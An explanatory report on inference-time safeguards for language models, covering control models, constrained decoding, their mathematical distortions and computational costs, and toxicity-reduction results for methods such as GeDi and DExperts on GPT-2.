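# Control models and mid-generation intervention in language models: how they block toxic or copied text, and why they can lower quality and raise cost

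## How a language model writes text, and where a safeguard can step in

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The same process that lets it answer questions and draft letters can also produce insults or a page of a novel from its training data. Some safeguards against this screen the user's request before the model starts, and some change the model itself through further training. Others act while the model is writing. A second trained model, called a control model, can influence the choice of each next piece, or a checker can reject, redirect or stop a passage partway through.

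Safeguards that act while a model is writing do not change the model itself, so they appeal to anyone who cannot afford to retrain it. They also have a reputation for making text worse and slower to produce. Judging whether that reputation is fair requires knowing how generation works, because quality and speed are lost at particular steps.

### From tokens to text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

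Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and a function called softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with only four possible words after "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the probabilities must sum to one, lowering the probability of any word raises the others.

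Decoding turns these distributions into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, in this case "all". The same prompt then always yields the same output, and the writing tends to be generic and repetitive, so practitioners rarely use greedy decoding with large models. They usually use sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "your" would come up about 15 times in a hundred. But a real vocabulary contains many improbable tokens, and their combined probability is high enough to produce odd sentences. A common remedy is to divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding.

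Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, because choosing the most probable token at each step can miss a more probable sequence. The textbook's chapter *Machine Translation* illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of "yes", "ok" and an end marker. "Yes" has probability 0.5 as the first token and "ok" has 0.4, so greedy decoding takes "yes", then "yes" again, for a combined probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It never reaches "ok ok", which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Beam search with a width of k extends each of its k partial texts by every possible next token, scores each extension by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities, and keeps the best k. This takes up to k runs of the model at each step. Translation systems generally use widths between 5 and 10, but people prefer sampled text for most other tasks. This preference matters when judging the evidence about safeguards,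 because some of them work by discarding candidates during beam search.

A language model must run again for each new token it generates. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes a loop in which each new token goes back through the model to generate the next one, until a special end token appears. One run through all the layers of the network is called a forward pass. The prompt needs only one forward pass, because all its tokens are available at the start and the model can process them in parallel. Engineers call this phase prefill. In the decode phase that follows, the model cannot generate the eleventh and twelfth tokens together, because the twelfth depends on the eleventh. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) makes an exception for diffusion and similar methods, which do not generate strictly one token after another.

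According to *SiFAR* (2026), every decoding step loads all the model's weights from memory to produce the next token, so memory speed limits decoding speed. Serving systems share each load among many users by processing their requests in the same pass. A 500-token answer still takes about 500 passes, so a safeguard that adds a little work to each pass adds it about 500 times.

### Where a safeguard can act

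Researchers sort safeguards in several ways. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that work during training from those that work at inference, when the model is in use. *SoK* (2025), which covers defences against prompts designed to defeat a model's safety measures, groups those defences by whether they operate before, during or after the model's processing. Costs are easier to follow if safeguards are divided more finely, by the six places where they can act: the prompt, the model's weights, the choice of each token, the internal activations, the unfinished output and the finished output.

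At the prompt stage, a developer can add instructions in a system prompt, which comes before whatever the user types. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long and included an instruction not to provide information for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer can also put a guard model in front of the language model. A guard model is a classifier that judges text and can block it, but doesn't choose any of the words.

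Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training, and changing them means training it further. Makers of chat models routinely do this after pretraining the model on large amounts of text. They first use instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests with suitable responses. They then use preference alignment, which trains it on pairs of answers, usually labelled by people as accepted or rejected. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) describes this approach as expensive, because training costs grow with the size of the model and each model needs its own alignment.

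Control models influence the choice of each token. For each candidate token, a control model typically estimates how well the continuation would satisfy a constraint such as "not toxic". The system combines this estimate with the probability from the base model, meaning the language model without its safeguard, often by multiplying the two. Most such systems do this at every step, whether or not the text is going wrong, so their intervention is proactive. *CARE* (2025) classifies two other techniques as decoding-time intervention: changing sampling settings such as temperature, and contrastive decoding, which uses a second model to adjust the logits of the first.

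A safeguard can also act on the model's activations, the intermediate values that the network computes during a forward pass. Activation steering adds something to these values or removes something from them to change what the model writes. It requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who only sends prompts and receives text does not have. Some methods intervene in more than one place, such as SafeInfer. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes it as first adding a "safety amplification vector" during the forward pass and then shifting the next-token distribution.

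Other safeguards check the text as the model generates it, without changing the model's calculations. A guard model that judges unfinished output is called a streaming guard. *NExT-Guard* (2026) is a recent example that needs no additional training or labels for individual tokens. When a check finds a problem, the system can stop, go back to an earlier point and try again, or redirect the text. Passages that pass the check go through unchanged, so this approach is called selective intervention.

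Checking the finished output is simpler because the checker has the whole answer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, gives the example of Guardrails AI, an open-source framework that can validate text after generation. But by then the system has already done the computation needed to write the answer, and if it displayed the words as it generated them, the user has already read them.

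This report covers safeguards that act during generation, on the choice of tokens, the activations or the unfinished text. It discusses prompt filters, extra training and checks on finished answers mainly for comparison.

### The complaint against control models

In *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) raise three objections that frame much of the debate over control models. First, a developer needs a specific control model for each constraint and sometimes has to train it together with the base model, so adding a rule against gender-biased content, for instance, adds expense. Second, steering every token can lower the quality of the writing by pushing it towards words far from the base model's top choices. Third, intervening at every step takes extra time and computation.

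One of these objections can apply to a method when the others don't. A checker may need a lot of training and still leave harmless text exactly as the base model wrote it. A fixed list of forbidden words needs no training but can make sentences clumsy. Another method might preserve fluency well but double spending on hardware. Evidence for one objection is therefore weak evidence for the others.

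Dong and colleagues described the three limitations while introducing a competing system, which rejects unsuitable candidates during beam search and was designed to avoid those problems. *Light Alignment* (2026), which also proposes an alternative, similarly argues that more recent decoding-time methods, including SafeInfer, save on training but often add computation, reduce usefulness and transfer poorly between models. Liang and colleagues, who were surveying the field, also list reduced fluency among its main challenges, so the quality objection is harder to attribute to rivalry alone.

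### Measuring quality, safety and cost

Liang and colleagues divide quality into fluency, helpfulness and diversity, and their examples show that text can have one of these without another. "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" stays on the topic but is not fluent. "I can't answer" is fluent and harmless but doesn't help the person asking.

Perplexity is the standard automatic measure of fluency. A scoring model goes through the text and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

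perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

In the textbook example, "So long and thanks for" continues with "all", which has probability 0.44, and then "the", which has probability 0.77. The product of these probabilities is about 0.339, and raising it to the power −1/2 gives a perplexity of 1.7, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely options at each step. If a safeguard replaces "all" with "that", which has probability 0.08, and the following token still has probability 0.77, perplexity rises to 4.0. Researchers use perplexity to capture how natural a text reads, with lower values counting as better. Strictly, it measures how predictable the text was to one scoring model, so perplexities from studies that used different scorers are not comparable.

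Researchers have usually measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service's page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The toxicity score runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to estimate how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score does not correspond to agreement among human annotators or to severity, so Dong and colleagues read it too literally when they interpret 0.9 as nine readers in ten objecting. Hartmann's team found 61 papers that used the service to evaluate language models, so much of the literature depends on it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service ends on December 31, 2026.

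Studies of copying often estimate how much of a source a model has reproduced by reporting the longest common subsequence, the largest number of tokens that occur in the same order in two texts, with gaps allowed. If each word is a token, "the cat lay on a mat" and "the cat sat on the mat" share a subsequence of four, "the cat on mat". Dividing by the length of the generated text gives a normalised value, here 4/6, or about 0.67, so long answers don't score worse merely because they are long. Verbatim copying, which means reproducing a passage word for word, is narrower, because a subsequence can skip words that differ. The subsequence measure is a stand-in for a legal judgement, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that how to measure infringement remains an open question.

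A safeguard can achieve an excellent toxicity score by blocking nearly everything. The false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless test items that the safeguard flags, shows when this is happening. If a guard model blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless requests, the rate is 2 percent. Streaming guards check each answer many times, so their false-positive rate per answer can be much higher than their rate per check. At 0.1 percent per check, a guard that makes 200 checks on each answer would interrupt about 18 percent of harmless answers if the errors were independent. Errors on neighbouring tokens are probably not independent, in which case the true figure would be lower.

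Overhead, the extra time or computation that a safeguard adds, needs more than one measure. Time to first token is how long a user waits before any response appears, which the IETF draft *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026) counts from the start of the request to the arrival of the first output token. Throughput is how fast the system produces text for all its users together. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) calculates it for the decode phase as the output tokens per request, times the number of requests in the batch, divided by the time taken. If a system finishes eight simultaneous answers of 100 tokens each in four seconds, its throughput is 200 tokens per second, although each user receives only 25 tokens per second.

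Where a safeguard acts largely determines which of these figures it affects. A prompt filter that must finish before the model starts delays the first token but does not slow the ones that follow. A control model slows every token after the first and lowers throughput. A system that holds back the entire answer for a final check can write at full speed, but the user sees nothing until the end.

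## Theory: why changing a model's word choices costs quality and time

Much of the loss in quality and speed from control models comes from multiplying each token's base probability by the control model's score.

### The product rule

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) derived the operation from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information. The probability of each next token, given that the finished text will have some attribute such as formality, is proportional to the token's ordinary probability times the probability that a text continuing with that token will have the attribute. The base model already supplies the first probability, so the control model only has to estimate the second.

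Many systems add a strength, w, that makes the controller count for more or less:

new probability of token i = pᵢ × sᵢʷ / Σⱼ (pⱼ × sⱼʷ)

Here pᵢ is the base probability and sᵢ is the controller's score, from 0 to 1. Dividing by the sum over all candidates makes the new probabilities add up to one. At w = 0 the controller has no effect, and w = 1 gives Bayes' rule. The formula is equivalent to adding w × log sᵢ to each token's logit. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) uses this additive form for guided decoding.

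Suppose four tokens could come next:

| Token | Base probability | Controller's score | Probability at w = 1 | Probability at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.000 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.279 | 0.017 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.419 | 0.695 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.147 | 0.288 |

Without a controller, the model picks the fourth token 5% of the time. This rises to about 15% at w = 1 and about 29% at w = 4, by which point the base model's most likely token is almost never chosen. The average score of the chosen token rises from 0.32 without a controller to 0.62 at w = 1 and 0.90 at w = 4. The third and fourth tokens have similar scores, so the choice between them still depends mostly on their base probabilities. Above about w = 20, the fourth token becomes the most likely of all, even though it has the lowest base probability.

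Yang and Klein noted that raising the strength would be trivial, but they chose not to because doing so "deviates from our Bayesian factorization". Others do adjust it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the strength a precise meaning using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has drifted from another. It is the average, over tokens drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. In the table, the KL divergence is 0.39 at w = 1 and 1.52 at w = 4.

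Mudgal's team looked for the next-token distribution that maximises strength × expected gain in value − KL divergence, which measures drift from the base model. The value of an unfinished text is the average reward it would earn if the base model finished it. They proved that exactly one distribution is best, and that it multiplies each base probability by the exponential of strength times value. If the logarithm of the controller's score is used as the value, this is the product rule. The strength therefore sets how much drift is accepted for a given gain in value. At a single step, no other rule gains more value for the same drift, but even a perfect controller has to drift from the base model to raise the value.

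How much a model's probabilities should change is clearer for whole texts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) analyzes reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a numerical reward. If training maximizes only reward, the best model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. A penalty for KL divergence from the base model prevents this collapse. The best model then multiplies the base probability of each text by an exponential of that text's reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the starting belief.

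They also consider a yes-or-no requirement, such as never writing a curse word. The ideal model gives texts that violate it a probability of zero and scales up all the others by the same factor. If one acceptable text was twice as likely as another before, it still is. The ideal model therefore doesn't change the style of acceptable writing, so any damage to that style comes from departing from this ideal.

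### Errors at a single step

A controller can distort harmless text by scoring it wrongly. The product rule has no threshold for intervening, so it changes the base probabilities unless every candidate gets the same score, in which case the common factor cancels out. Raising the strength w magnifies the controller's mistakes as well as its correct judgements. Suppose all four tokens in the table are harmless, but the controller scores the first at 0.5, because the word often appears in abuse, and the others at 0.9. At w = 4, the probability of the first token falls from 0.50 to about 0.09.

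Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, limit how far small scoring errors can shift the output distribution. They studied output that has to follow a formal grammar, such as computer code, and used the product rule at w = 1. If every score is within δ of its true value, and the true scores of the allowed tokens average m when weighted by base probability, the resulting distribution differs from the correct one by at most δ / (m − δ). The difference is measured on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With errors of up to 0.01 and an average score of 0.9, the limit is about 0.011. With the same errors and an average score of 0.02, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Small errors therefore do little harm where most continuations are acceptable, but they can distort the distribution badly where few are.

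Controllers also have to score a text before its meaning is clear. "You are such a" could become an insult or a compliment. Yang and Klein train their controller on every prefix of each example text, labelled according to how the whole text turned out, so an ambiguous opening appears with both labels and gets a middling score. That score is right if the examples represent what the base model would go on to write. Mudgal and colleagues proved that this kind of training leads towards the true value function when the training texts come from the base model itself. Comments written by someone else may continue the same opening differently, so a controller trained on them may score it wrongly.

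*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a controller whose scores are accurate but arrive one token late. Every candidate for the next token gets the same score, because the score doesn't yet reflect that token, so the product rule returns the base distribution unchanged. The controller has no effect on the text, even though its scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two.

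### Filtering each step and choosing among acceptable texts

Some safeguards block any token that would immediately break a rule, without predicting whether later text will break it. Such a safeguard is a very simple controller that scores each token 1 or 0 based on the text so far. It guarantees that the output obeys the rule, but it doesn't produce the ideal distribution that Korbak and colleagues describe.

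Suppose a model can open a sentence in two ways. It picks opening A with probability 0.9, but only 10 percent of the endings it would then write are acceptable. It picks opening B with probability 0.1, and 90 percent of the endings it would then write are acceptable. Acceptable texts that begin with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and those that begin with B have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. True conditioning, which is equivalent to generating many texts and keeping only the acceptable ones, would therefore produce each opening half the time.

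A filter that acts only on the ending doesn't change how likely each opening is, so A keeps its probability of 0.9. After A, the filter has to force an ending that the base model would write only a tenth of the time. Texts beginning with A end up almost twice as common as they should be, and texts beginning with B a fifth as common.

The product rule avoids this problem if its scores are right. With scores of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and w = 1, it picks each opening half the time. At w = 4, it overcorrects and picks A only about 0.14 percent of the time. True conditioning has no equivalent of w, because a whole text is either acceptable or not, and raising 1 or 0 to the fourth power changes nothing. A controller with a high w therefore steers away from openings that only make unacceptable text more likely, and rarely produces the acceptable texts that begin that way. If A is a sensitive subject,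 the model will avoid the subject instead of writing about it acceptably. In a parallel result for temperature, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening the choice of each token gives a different distribution from sharpening the choice among whole texts.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) shows the same effect in real sentences. A model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. A token filter allowed "mortg", "infl" and "meet" because each was still short enough, but the model then had no natural way to finish the word within the limit. True conditioning would have made those beginnings less likely.

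The distortion can be very large. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes two letters, each A or B, with AA banned. If all four pairs were equally likely before the ban, the three permitted pairs should each have a probability of one third. A filter instead gives AB one half, because all of AA's probability moves to AB. If B follows A only once in 10,000 times, AB should almost never appear, but the filter still produces it half the time, about 5,000 times too often.

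Nie and colleagues found that filtering by a grammar does no harm if and only if every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a valid text. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on strings of balanced brackets. The gap between filtering and true conditioning was 0.996 on the scale from 0 to 1. This case is extreme because, without filtering, the model had only about one chance in ten million of writing a valid string. On small sets of valid strings in JSON, a common data format, the gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

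By contrast, nearly every answer a model might give to an ordinary chatbot question is acceptable. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows why this helps. At each step, filtering divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by their combined base probability, and these factors multiply over the text. Over ten steps, a combined probability of 0.5 at each step makes the surviving text 1,024 times as likely as it was under the base model, while 0.99 makes it only about 1.1 times as likely.

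### How errors build up

Once the system has chosen a token, the base model treats it as part of the text and continues from there. In one of Melcer and colleagues' tests, a filter stopped a model from using the letter "i" in instructions for tying a tie. The model wrote "necktube", and the rest of the answer became instructions for folding the necktube, looping it and tucking in its end.

Filtering can also make a model repeat itself endlessly. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), this is a general failure of constrained decoding and happens more often with smaller models. Penalising repeated tokens can stop the repetition, but it does not correct the distorted probabilities.

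Even errors too small to notice at any one step can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, in which acceptable texts are those without a *c*. The base model picks all three equally often, so an ideal safeguard would produce *a* and *b* in equal numbers. Suppose the controller correctly rules out *c* but scores any text ending in *a* 10 percent too high. The system then never produces *c*, but it picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, instead of 0.5. In a text of 100 letters, this means about 52 *a*'s instead of 50, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In 10,000 letters, it means about 5,240 instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations from the expected number. They proved that the gap between the system's distribution of texts and the ideal one grows at least in proportion to the size of the error times the square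 root of the text's length, until the two distributions barely overlap.

Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that errors do not build up as the text gets longer if the controller's scores are consistent, meaning that they would be exactly right for some slightly different requirement. When scores are consistent, the score of an unfinished text equals the average score of its possible continuations. Controllers are usually trained by fitting scores to examples, which does not ensure this consistency.

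### Repairs and their price

The surest way to sample only acceptable texts is rejection sampling, which means generating whole texts and discarding the unacceptable ones. If a fraction Z of the base model's texts is acceptable, each accepted text takes 1/Z attempts on average (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*). In the example with openings A and B, Z is 0.18, so each accepted text takes about 5.6 attempts on average.

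Rejecting a whole text and generating a new one can become impractical as texts get longer. If each token has an independent probability p of causing a violation, a text of d tokens has no violations with probability (1 − p)ᵈ. With p at 0.01, it takes about 7.5 attempts on average to get an acceptable text of 200 tokens and about 152 to get one of 500 tokens. With p at 0.0001, a 500-token text takes only 1.05 attempts. Rejection is therefore practical only for a model that rarely produces violations.

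Park and colleagues' grammar-aligned decoding (2024) tries to reduce wasted work with an algorithm called ASAp, which remembers each failed text and removes that text's probability before trying again. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Melcer and colleagues tested it on requests to write without a particular vowel, stopping each run after 2,000 calls to the model. ASAp often produced only a few words and averaged 321 calls per output token. Their own method backtracks only part of the way after a violation, usually to a recent point where the model had several plausible options. It averaged 4.2 calls per token but only approximates the correct distribution.

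Sequential Monte Carlo generates several partial texts at once. The system extends each one by a token, gives it a weight that reflects how hard it was to continue without breaking the rule, and then copies promising texts and drops poor ones. The weights correct for a filter's failure to look beyond the next token. Lew and colleagues say the method takes about as much computation as beam search. Loula and colleagues used ten partial texts and found that checks such as running a piece of code rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Without the copying and dropping, the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the distribution the filter produces and the one it should produce.

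Backtracking can also stop errors from building up. At each step, Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the controller's scores. Given an exact test for finished texts, it comes as close as desired to the correct distribution, even when the scores for unfinished text are somewhat wrong. But its running time grows with the cube of the text's length, or with the square in an improved version, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight or four, compared with two for ordinary generation.

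Learning the correction in advance takes less computation. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,000 unfiltered outputs for each grammar to predict whether a partial text would end up valid. The system multiplies the filtered probabilities by these predictions. On average, this cut the KL divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of what filtering alone gave. It took at most 1.25 times as long as filtering, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The learned correction is effectively a control model, which complicates the complaint against control models because a good one makes a rigid filter less damaging.

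*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) examined samplers, including sequential Monte Carlo, designed to make the most likely whole texts even more likely. The samplers did not accurately reproduce the intended distribution with realistic amounts of computation. Their target differs from a safety rule, but the difficulty of sampling whole texts is much the same, so the more ambitious repairs call for some caution.

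### Counting the computation

The cost of an ordinary control model is easier to estimate. Let one forward pass of the base model cost 1, and let a pass of the controller cost r, which is roughly its size relative to the base model. If a single controller pass scores every possible next token, each token costs 1 + r. If the controller has to read each candidate separately, the cost of scoring k candidates is

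1 + k × r

per token. With a controller a tenth the size of the base model, scoring everything at once costs 1.1. Scoring 20 candidates separately costs 3, and scoring 200 costs 21. This is why Yang and Klein used a light controller and considered only the base model's 200 most probable tokens. With a controller a thousandth of the base model's size, 200 candidates bring the cost to just 1.2. The shortcut has a drawback, since a suitable word in 201st place can never appear.

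Troshin and colleagues explain that a controller that scores every token at once summarises the text so far as a list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for each token. When the lists are much shorter than the vocabulary, they can't represent every possible pattern of scores. For example, they can fail on a long register of names in which a given surname is acceptable after some first names and forbidden after others. In the toxicity and sentiment data that Troshin and colleagues examined, the scores were simple enough for this design to work about as well as one that needs more computation.

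A system with one controller for wanted text and another for unwanted text takes 1 + 2r times the base model's computation if each controller scores everything in one pass. A checker that reads the text only every 20 tokens adds r/20 per token. If a system discards a fraction f of what it writes, it generates 1/(1 − f) tokens for each one it keeps, so discarding a fifth of the text increases computation by a quarter. Mudgal and colleagues also tried writing K candidate blocks of M tokens and keeping the best, which multiplies the base model's computation by K. The user waits for one block, rather than K complete answers, before seeing any text. In their experiments, this method needed up to ten times fewer candidates to match the reward of choosing among complete answers.

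These sums count computation, which doesn't determine waiting time on its own. A controller that scores all next tokens from the existing text can run alongside the base model on separate hardware. One that scores only certain candidates must wait for the base model to propose them, although it can then process them together. Software also affects waiting time. Dong and colleagues measured 0.98 seconds to generate 50 tokens with GeDi, against 0.12 seconds with the base model alone, even though GeDi is a control model that needs no separate pass for each candidate.

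### What the arithmetic leaves open

None of this shows how much worse the writing gets. KL divergence is the same for a shift towards an apt synonym as for an equal shift towards nonsense. Mudgal and colleagues use KL divergence as a proxy for damage to the model's abilities, which is reasonable but still an assumption.

Perplexity has a similar weakness, because a reader may or may not mind a rise in it. Yang and Klein had their system complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The base model's lines had an average perplexity of 44, the controlled lines 71 and Shakespeare's own lines 334. They point out that the scoring model was meant for more modern English.

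Readers noticed the drop in quality when Melcer and colleagues tested writing without a particular vowel. Four AI researchers each rated 25 answers for quality, ignoring whether they obeyed the rule. Unrestricted answers averaged 4.68 out of 5, filtered answers 3.56 and answers from the backtracking method 4.52. The test was small, but filtering lowered the ratings a lot, and backtracking recovered most of the loss.

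The same team's programming test gave a very different result. The rule forbade calls to functions that don't exist. The larger of two models passed 30.6 percent of tasks unaided, 30.8 percent with a filter and 31.6 percent with backtracking. Accuracy also rose when Loula and colleagues made a model follow the grammar of a database language, from 53.1 percent to 55.9 percent with a plain filter and 59.7 percent with weights that corrected the filter's bias. They suggest that this bias may be less severe in code-like tasks than in ordinary prose. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that small models gain more than large ones from constraints that match the task.

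A ban on a vowel interferes with almost every sentence, while a ban on calls to nonexistent functions only occasionally changes the output, and prevents a mistake when it does. A rule against toxic text could resemble either ban, depending on how often the base model would break it and how often the controller wrongly flags harmless words.

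## Toxicity experiments with trained control models

Most of the well-known control models date from 2019 to 2023. Their developers tested them mainly on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the models was trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The results are old, but people still cite them as evidence of control models' drawbacks, and two teams reran some of the methods in 2026. The results also help show whether a rule against toxic text acts more like the ban on a vowel or the ban on nonexistent functions.

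### The shared test

Nearly all these experiments use a test from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues. The test has about 100,000 prompts, each a sentence fragment from the web, such as "So when the husband called the agency's office and explained what had happened". The language model continues the sentence, and a classifier scores the continuation for toxicity.

In *DExperts* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 nontoxic prompts and scored each continuation with Perspective API. Later teams mostly follow this procedure. Maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. For two prompts whose highest scores are 0.8 and 0.2, maximum toxicity is 0.5 and toxicity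 probability is 50 percent.

Both figures describe the worst of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than the rate at which someone reading a single continuation would see toxic text. GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, has a toxicity probability of 52 percent. If the continuations were independent, that would mean only about 3 percent of them are toxic. Toxic continuations probably cluster on certain prompts, which would make the true rate somewhat higher.

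A 20-token continuation is about one sentence, which is long enough to contain an insult or a clumsy phrase but too short to show how errors build up over a long answer. The prompts also contain no questions or requests, so the test can't measure whether a safeguard makes a model less helpful.

### How the controllers work

PPLM, short for Plug and Play Language Models, needs the least training. Dathathri and colleagues (2019) trained only a small classifier that estimates toxicity from the base model's activations. At each step, the base model proposes a token and the classifier scores the result. The system then works backwards through the network to find which changes to the stored activations would lower the score, makes a small change in that direction and computes the next-token distribution again. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation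 via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, explain that PPLM limits drift from the base model by blending the new distribution with the original one, multiplying the new probability raised to the power γ by the old one raised to 1 − γ. PPLM is very slow because it works backwards through the network for every token, which is normally done during training.

GeDi (Krause et al., 2021) uses a second language model, trained on labelled text to write in either a toxic or a non-toxic style. At each step, GeDi compares the probabilities this model gives a token under the two labels. Suppose a token has probability 0.02 under the non-toxic label and 0.08 under the toxic one, and the text so far fits both labels equally well. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the text is non-toxic once this token is added is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 0.2. GeDi uses this probability in the product rule.

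FUDGE multiplies the base model's probabilities by a classifier's predictions about the finished text. Yang and Klein tested it on poetry, topics and formality, so their paper has no toxicity results to compare with the others.

DExperts uses two language models. The expert learns from non-toxic online comments and the anti-expert from toxic ones. At each step, the system adjusts the base model's logits:

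new logit = base logit + α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

This amounts to the product rule with the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's as the score and α as the strength. Suppose the base model gives two options equal probability, the expert gives them 0.2 and 0.4, and the anti-expert gives them 0.4 and 0.2. At α = 2, the first option's probability falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent. Subtracting the anti-expert also cancels whatever the two models share. A word that is common in all online comments gets little or no boost, because both models give it a high probability. The method needs only the base model's output, and Liu and colleagues also applied it to GPT-3, using much smaller experts.

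CriticControl, by Kim and colleagues (2023), trains its controller by reinforcement learning. The base model writes texts, a reward model scores them, and a critic learns to predict the reward from an unfinished text. During generation, the critic's predictions raise or lower the probability of each candidate. The critic therefore learns from the base model's own writing, an approach that Mudgal and colleagues' proof supports, while DExperts learns from comments that people wrote. Dong and colleagues later reran CriticControl and GeDi to compare them with their own system.

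Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which Deng and Raffel introduced in 2023, applies an idea similar to FUDGE's to toxicity. According to Troshin and colleagues, its controller is trained on about two million online comments rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. It learns to predict a comment's rating from each of its prefixes, with more weight on longer prefixes. For a four-token comment, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. During generation, the system multiplies the predicted reward by a strength setting and adds the result to the logits of the base model's most probable tokens. The controller has to process each candidate token, so considering 20 candidates means processing 20 extra tokens at every step.

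Troshin and colleagues' more efficient low-rank version processes only one. They trained it to copy the full version's scores and to give roughly equal scores to all tokens unrelated to toxicity. Equal scores leave the base distribution unchanged, so this second part of the training lets the controller avoid intervening when toxicity isn't at issue. Without it, toxicity fell by a similar amount, but the text was slightly less fluent.

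### Results on GPT-2

Yang and colleagues compare the results from the DExperts experiments with those of their own system, UDDIA. All the methods in the table use GPT-2 Large. The row for extra training shows GPT-2 after further training on non-toxic web text, without a controller. PPLM was so slow that its row covers only a tenth of the prompts.

| Method | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per token |
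|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 | 0.03 |
| Extra training | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.03 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.58 | 1.40 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.03 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.10 |
| UDDIA, threshold 40 | 0.332 | 17.2% | 26.92 | 0.59 |
| UDDIA, threshold 30 | 0.341 | 18.9% | 22.64 | 0.70 |

PPLM took about 47 times as long as GPT-2 alone and raised perplexity by 28 percent, but hardly reduced toxicity. GeDi greatly reduced toxicity but more than doubled perplexity. DExperts reduced toxicity further and raised perplexity by 27 percent. Liu and colleagues report that it also did better than earlier methods when people judged the text.

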